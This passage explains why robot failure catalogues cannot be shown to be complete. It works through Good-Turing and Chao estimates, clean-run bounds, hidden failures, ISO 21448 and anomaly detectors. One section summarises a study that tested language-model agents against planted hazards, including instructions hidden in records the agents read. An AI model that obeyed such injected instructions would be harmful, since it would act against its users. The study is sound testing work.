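A catalogue with consistent labels and proven repairs can still lack the class that the next failure belongs to. Its compilers can estimate how much they have missed, but they can't show that the catalogue is complete.

### Two meanings of "complete"

A catalogue is complete in one sense if every failure fits one of its classes, and an "other" class is enough to guarantee that. A well-chosen grid does the same more informatively. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), the catalogue of language-model server faults mentioned earlier, sorts failures by the system layer where they begin and by whether standard monitoring detects them. Almost any failure begins in one of its five layers, so nearly every failure has a cell. But the ten cells contain only five documented failures. The layer for the language model's own behaviour is empty because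 Pandey and Singh found no case there with good enough evidence, and they kept it to mark the gap.

In the other sense, a catalogue is complete if it names every mechanism by which the system can fail. A safety argument would need this kind of completeness to conclude that a robot is safe because engineers have dealt with every class on the list. Adding an "other" class doesn't help, because it doesn't identify a mechanism that engineers could fix.

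The argument that no test record can establish this stronger kind of completeness has three premises:

1. Tests are finite, so a rare mechanism may not have occurred in any of them.
2. Instruments register only some failures, so a mechanism may have operated unnoticed.
3. Conditions and planners change, so a mechanism may appear later that did not exist during testing.

Any one of these premises is enough for the conclusion, but the limit on testing is the easiest to handle, because a team can calculate how much uncertainty remains after a finite test. The other two premises undermine that calculation, which assumes that the instruments register every failure and that the conditions stay the same.

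The argument has exceptions. A proof can rule out a mechanism wherever its assumptions hold, though it covers only the mechanisms named in it. A program could check every state of a small grid world, but a robot arm moves through continuous positions in scenes that nobody can list in full, so a program cannot check them all.

### What a series of clean tests rules out

As mentioned earlier, about 300 runs without a failure bring the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate below 1%. If the runs are independent and the true rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is

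(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing none in 300 runs is about 4.9%, just under the 5% that a 95% limit allows, and the chance is lower for higher failure rates. After n clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n (the rule of three).

The limit applies to whatever kind of failure the team counted. If no run failed in any way, it applies to all mechanisms combined, including any missing from the catalogue. If some runs failed but none broke a glass, it applies only to broken glasses.

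Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 repeats in each of ten scenes, and the scene alone determines whether the robot fails. The team then has ten independent results, and the upper limit on the share of scenes that cause failure is 26%.

### Estimating the missing classes

Most robots do fail during testing, and the recorded failures contain information about those still to come. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, showed how to use it, crediting the central formula to Alan Turing. The problem was to estimate the chance that the next animal caught belongs to a new species. For a catalogue, the equivalent is the missing mass, the probability that the next observed failure belongs to a class not yet seen. With n failures, of which f₁ are the only ones in their class, the estimate is

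missing mass ≈ f₁/n

If we set aside one of the n failures, its class is missing from the rest only if that failure was its single case. Repeating this for every failure gives f₁ missing classes in n tries, so f₁/n is the fraction of failures that would have been new to a catalogue built from the others.

If a catalogue sorts 500 failures into 12 classes, with four classes seen once and two seen twice, the estimated missing mass is the number of classes seen once divided by the number of failures. That is 4/500, or 0.8%, so about one further failure in 125 would belong to a new class. If the robot fails in one run out of ten, a failure of a new class would occur in about one run in 1,250.

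The number of missing classes is a separate question. Chao published a lower bound in 1984, and Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, review the methods that grew out of it. In the basic form given by Chao, Colwell and colleagues (2009), in *Sufficient sampling for asymptotic minimum species richness estimators*, with f₂ as the number of classes seen twice,

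estimated classes = classes seen + f₁²/(2f₂)

The example gives 12 + 16/4 = 16 classes. A class seen once accounts for about 2f₂/(nf₁) of all failures, here 0.2%, and the unseen classes together account for 0.8%. If an average unseen class is no more common than one seen once, there must be at least 0.8/0.2 = 4 unseen classes.

There could be many more, because very rare classes add little to the missing mass. No upper bound is possible, as Efron and Thisted (1976) pointed out when they estimated how many words Shakespeare knew but did not use. His works contain 31,534 different words, 14,376 of them used only once and 4,343 twice. Efron and Thisted's method gives a minimum of 35,000 further words, and the basic formula gives a minimum of about 23,800, so both can be right.

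Many classes can also remain unseen when the missing mass is small. Chao and colleagues analysed a British light-trap survey with 15,609 moths and butterflies of 240 species. The next insect caught had only a 0.22% chance of being a new species, but the formula gave a total of at least 296 species. Finding the rest would take at least another 166,500 insects. By the same method, the robot team would need about 460 more failures to find 90% of its estimated 16 classes and about 1,800 more to find them all.

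These formulas treat each failure as a separate draw. If a loose cable causes six failures in one afternoon, its class looks well established although it reflects a single event. Chao and Colwell describe a version that counts sampling units, such as days, instead of single cases. With T days, Q₁ classes seen on only one day and Q₂ seen on exactly two, the estimated number of unseen classes is

((T − 1)/T) × Q₁²/(2Q₂)

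Suppose the 500 failures come from 50 days, and two of the classes with several cases occurred on only one day each. Then Q₁ is 6, Q₂ is 2, and the estimated total rises from 16 classes to about 21.

### How far to trust the estimates

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the same statistics to software testing. A program called a fuzzer generates random inputs, and the tester records which behaviour each input triggers. Each input corresponds to an animal and each behaviour to a species. Böhme ran a widely used fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate with more inputs.

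Software testers can generate millions of inputs, but a robot team may have only a few hundred failures. Böhme cites a general bound on the missing-mass estimate: its mean squared error is below 1/n, where n is the number of failures here. For 500 failures, the bound guarantees only that the typical error is below about 4.5 percentage points, which is much larger than the estimate of 0.8%. The real error is probably far smaller, but one case can still make a large difference. If one of the two cases in a class seen twice had instead belonged to a common class, the estimated total would be 24.5 classes instead of 16.

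*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that, without assumptions about how common the classes are, no method can guarantee an arbitrarily small relative error when estimating the missing mass, which is the total probability of the classes not yet seen. The proof establishes an error of only one part in 10,000, so the shortage of cases matters much more for a robot team.

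Böhme states that the estimates cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate and errors that the analysis can detect, and that the frequencies of the classes must stay roughly constant. The fuzzer in the study violated this last condition to some extent because it reused inputs that had led to new behaviour, but this effect weakened over time. A robot team violates it more seriously whenever it repairs a common failure or searches for difficult scenes.

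### When the class list or the planner changes

The estimates also depend on how the compilers draw the boundaries between classes. The table shows, with invented counts, how three changes affect the example.

| Version | Failures | Classes seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Missing mass | Estimated classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 500 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 0.8% | 16 |
| "Missed grasp" split into five classes, two of them seen once | 500 | 16 | 6 | 2 | 1.2% | 25 |
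| The four single cases merged into "other" | 500 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 9 |
| New planner, counted separately | 50 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 8% | 12 |

The split adds nine classes to the estimated total without any new failures. The merger makes the catalogue look perfectly complete, although the team knows no more about its rarest failures than before. Compilers should therefore decide what makes two failures different before they calculate anything. Under the earlier rule that two failures differ if preventing one would not prevent the other, this merger would be allowed only if one repair would prevent all four.

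With the new planner, the same numbers of rare classes give a missing-mass estimate ten times as high, because there are only 50 failures. Pooling them with the old 500 would give an estimate for a mix of two planners, only one of which is still in use. The team can instead count how many of the 50 fall outside the original 12 classes. Even if none do, the upper limit on the share outside the list is 5.8%, so the old estimate of 0.8% no longer has direct support. A new planner can also reach actions that the old one never tried, including rare false attractions, which a larger search is more likely to find.

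### Failures that the instruments do not register

Böhme compares the limits of testing to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh. Counting the catch can't show what slipped through. Similarly, counting the entries in a failure log, which is usually biased towards conspicuous failures, can't show which failures it missed.

Pandey and Singh describe a failure of this kind in their own tests. Two processes handling the same conversation each read its history, added a turn and wrote the history back, so the second erased the first one's turn. The server reported every request as successful, and error rates and response times looked normal. They noticed only because they were also measuring how consistently the language model kept to its persona, and that score had dropped. Similarly, a robot arm might deliver a cup to the right place, upright and on time, but with a hairline crack.

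A measurement can also stay flat while performance collapses. In *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) trained a world model and a policy on a simulated two-legged walker, then varied the ground's friction. Their metric, iKCE, averages the squared differences between each state in a rollout and the state that constant-velocity motion would have produced. They applied it to the height and vertical speed of the walker's body. Footfalls and slips change the body's speed, so the metric should respond to friction.

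As friction fell from 0.5 to 0.1 times its normal value, the policy's reward dropped from about 650 to 200. Over rollouts of 64 steps (1.6 seconds), iKCE for the model's predictions showed no detectable trend across the friction range. For rollouts executed in the physics simulator, it rose by about two thirds with each tenfold drop in friction. (The paper gives 25% per tenfold change, but its fitted slope implies 25% per 2.7-fold change.) The metric therefore responded to friction at this length, but the model's predictions failed to reflect it, which is the failure Schäfer and colleagues had set out to test for.

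Over 16 steps, iKCE did not change with friction even in the simulator, because the effects of slipping take several footfalls to build up. A team that checked only short rollouts would see no change in either the model or the simulator, and might conclude that the model handles slippery ground as well as the simulator does.

It is less clear why the model's predictions did not change with friction. The original model was trained only at normal friction, but a second model trained on the whole range showed the same problem. Both received only five observations before predicting, covering an eighth of a second, which may be too short to reveal how slippery the ground is. The experiment also used only one simulated body.

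A team can cause a failure on purpose and check that an instrument's reading changes before treating a flat reading as evidence that the failure is absent. This works for suspected failures such as slipping, but it can't test the instrument against a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

### Failures that need a combination of conditions

Most tests change one condition at a time. A robot may cope with dim light and with a shiny cup but lose sight of the rim when it meets both. Evidence on how often this kind of thing happens comes from software agents. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave 16 language models everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as changing a password, and planted up to four hazards:

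- a message in which someone other than the user asks for a change to the task
- an instruction hidden in a record that the agent has to read
- a request that would require changes in an app outside the task
- an error message that leaves it unclear whether an action went through

The tasks were run without hazards, with each hazard alone, and with all applicable hazards together. Of the failures flagged in the combined runs, 18.9% did not occur in any of the matching single-hazard runs.

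Lia and Roy Dipta call this figure an upper bound. They matched runs by attempt number, so an agent that sometimes fails by chance could fail the combined run and pass the others even if the hazards didn't interact. The single-hazard runs did not predict where the counted failures would occur, but every failure was of a known kind. Seven detectors, all defined in advance, flagged the failures, so a new kind could not have been counted.

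Adding up the losses from single-hazard tests can also overstate the combined loss. Tested separately, the four hazards reduced task success by a total of 67.3 percentage points, but together they reduced it by only 38.2 points, because different hazards often made the same tasks fail. A team therefore can't calculate the effect of a combination from tests of its parts.

Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Suppose a team identifies ten conditions that might matter, each either normal or difficult. Testing each of the 45 pairs 300 times takes 13,500 runs, or 28 days of continuous work at three minutes per run. Testing all 1,024 combinations 300 times each takes 307,200 runs, or about 21 months. A robot that passes all the pair tests may still fail when three conditions are difficult at once, and even the full set of combinations leaves out any condition the team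 did not list.

### Limiting the risk without a complete list

A safety argument may not need a complete list if it can show that the combined rate of harm from listed and unlisted mechanisms is acceptably low. The rule of three gives an upper bound on that rate, provided the test runs resemble normal service and the instruments would register the harm. This approach works well for mild and fairly frequent failures, and 300 runs without recorded harm may be enough to justify a trial with plastic cups.

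Ruling out rare and serious failures takes many more runs. A robot that moves 1,000 cups a day and harms someone in 1% of runs would injure ten people a day. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in a million takes three million clean runs, or 17 years for one robot at three minutes per run. A fleet of 100 could finish in about two months, but only if the robots, their software and their surroundings were equivalent and stayed the same throughout.

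Littlewood and Strigini explained these limits in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). One of their examples is a requirement that aircraft systems fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours. Testing a single system for that long would take over 100,000 years. They also showed that a clean record supports only modest predictions. If every failure rate seems equally likely beforehand, a robot with 300 clean runs has about a 50% chance of completing another 300 without failure. This is consistent with the 1% limit, because even a rate well below 1% makes a failure in 300 runs quite likely.

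A team can also simplify the problem by restricting the robot's operating conditions. If the robot handles only ten kinds of cup, under fixed lighting, with fixed cameras and nobody within reach, fewer failure mechanisms can operate and fewer combinations need testing. Restrictions also slow the changes that make old estimates obsolete.

However, a restriction works only if someone can tell when the robot has left the permitted conditions. Schäfer and colleagues' walker policy lost over half its normal reward once friction fell to 0.2. Restricting the walker to surfaces with friction above 0.5 would avoid this loss, but only if the walker could measure friction. People also cannot restrict a condition they don't know is important. The operators of the underwater robot Sentry could have set a rule about attached sensors only after learning that one of them caused drag.

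ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, for example when a driver-assistance system misreads an unusual scene. It divides scenarios into four areas according to whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous. Developers look for unknown hazardous scenarios, reduce the risk from those they find, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, without having to show that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain.

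The standard doesn't cover warehouse robots, but a robot catalogue can borrow the idea by giving unlisted failures an entry of their own. With the invented figures from above, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry for unlisted failures |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.8% of further failures; at least four more classes |
| Basis | 500 failures in 12 classes; four seen once, two seen twice |
| System | Named versions of the world model, scoring rule and planner |
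| Conditions | Ten kinds of cup; fixed cameras and lighting |
| Instruments | Two cameras and a gripper force sensor; no microphone |
| Not covered | Damage out of view; combinations of conditions not tested |
| Recalculate when | The model, planner, cameras or class definitions change |

The estimate in the first row covers only failures that the listed instruments could detect under the listed conditions. The "not covered" row has no number because the data provide no basis for one.

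### Detectors that need no list of classes

A robot may be able to react to a failure that no catalogue lists, because some detectors learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when something departs from it.

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a failure detector for a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. They trained a small world model only on normal runs. The model predicts the next camera images and joint readings, along with its own uncertainty, which tends to rise in unfamiliar situations. The detector flags a run if the smoothed uncertainty exceeds a threshold set on other normal runs.

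On average over 32 random splits of the calibration data, the detector flagged 95.1% of failed runs and wrongly flagged about 12% of normal ones. In one example, the uncertainty rose sharply before the robot dropped the cable, so an alarm might come early enough to stop the arm.

These results rest on nine failed runs and seven normal ones. Even if a detector caught all nine failures, the 95% interval for its detection rate would be about 66% to 100%. Most of the failures were also of one kind, a dropped cable, so the test is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch a variety of unfamiliar failures. A separate simulated test is more relevant to that question. Ward and colleagues recoloured an object or reduced its friction, changes the model had not trained on, and the uncertainty was generally higher than normal.

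The threshold-setting method limits false alarms, provided new runs resemble the calibration runs, but it gives no guarantee about missed failures. Ward and colleagues warn that harmless changes, such as a different background colour, may trigger alarms. The detector could also miss a failure such as the robot smoothly plugging a cable into the wrong socket, because its movements may look normal. And if the "normal" training runs include a failure that nobody noticed, the detector learns to accept it.

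While that detector monitors the robot as it works, *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) checks a world model's predictions before anyone knows the outcome. A network trained on real transitions between latent states estimates how far each predicted state lies from the states that could really follow the current one. The method requires no examples of wrong predictions.

Alrasheed and colleagues tested MEND on two simulated navigation tasks, counting the half of the predictions with the larger errors as wrong. MEND's AUROC for identifying the wrong predictions was 0.80 in one task and 0.69 in the other, compared with 0.50 for guessing. MEND is therefore accurate enough to flag predictions for review, but not accurate enough to justify trusting the predictions it doesn't flag.

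MEND ignores the action that led to a predicted state, which is its main weakness and a serious one for planning. Alrasheed and colleagues distinguish states that can't follow under any action, such as an agent inside a wall, from states that could follow but not from the action taken. MEND is suited only to the first kind. A separate check that did use the action performed no better than chance. Suppose a robot arm's model predicts that a cup will be held firmly in the gripper, when the grip will in fact slip. Because a firmly held cup is a possible state, MEND would probably not flag the prediction, and planners tend to exploit this kind of false success.

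The two detectors could partly make up for each other's weaknesses. When the cup slips, the next camera image will differ from the prediction, and a detector like the one Ward and colleagues built might pick up the difference. But neither detector would register a glass that breaks out of view.

The catalogue's compilers can also examine alarms that match no listed class, since these may point to new classes. But they should keep these cases out of the 500 failures used to estimate the missing mass. The detector selects whatever looks unusual, so including them would inflate the number of classes seen only once.
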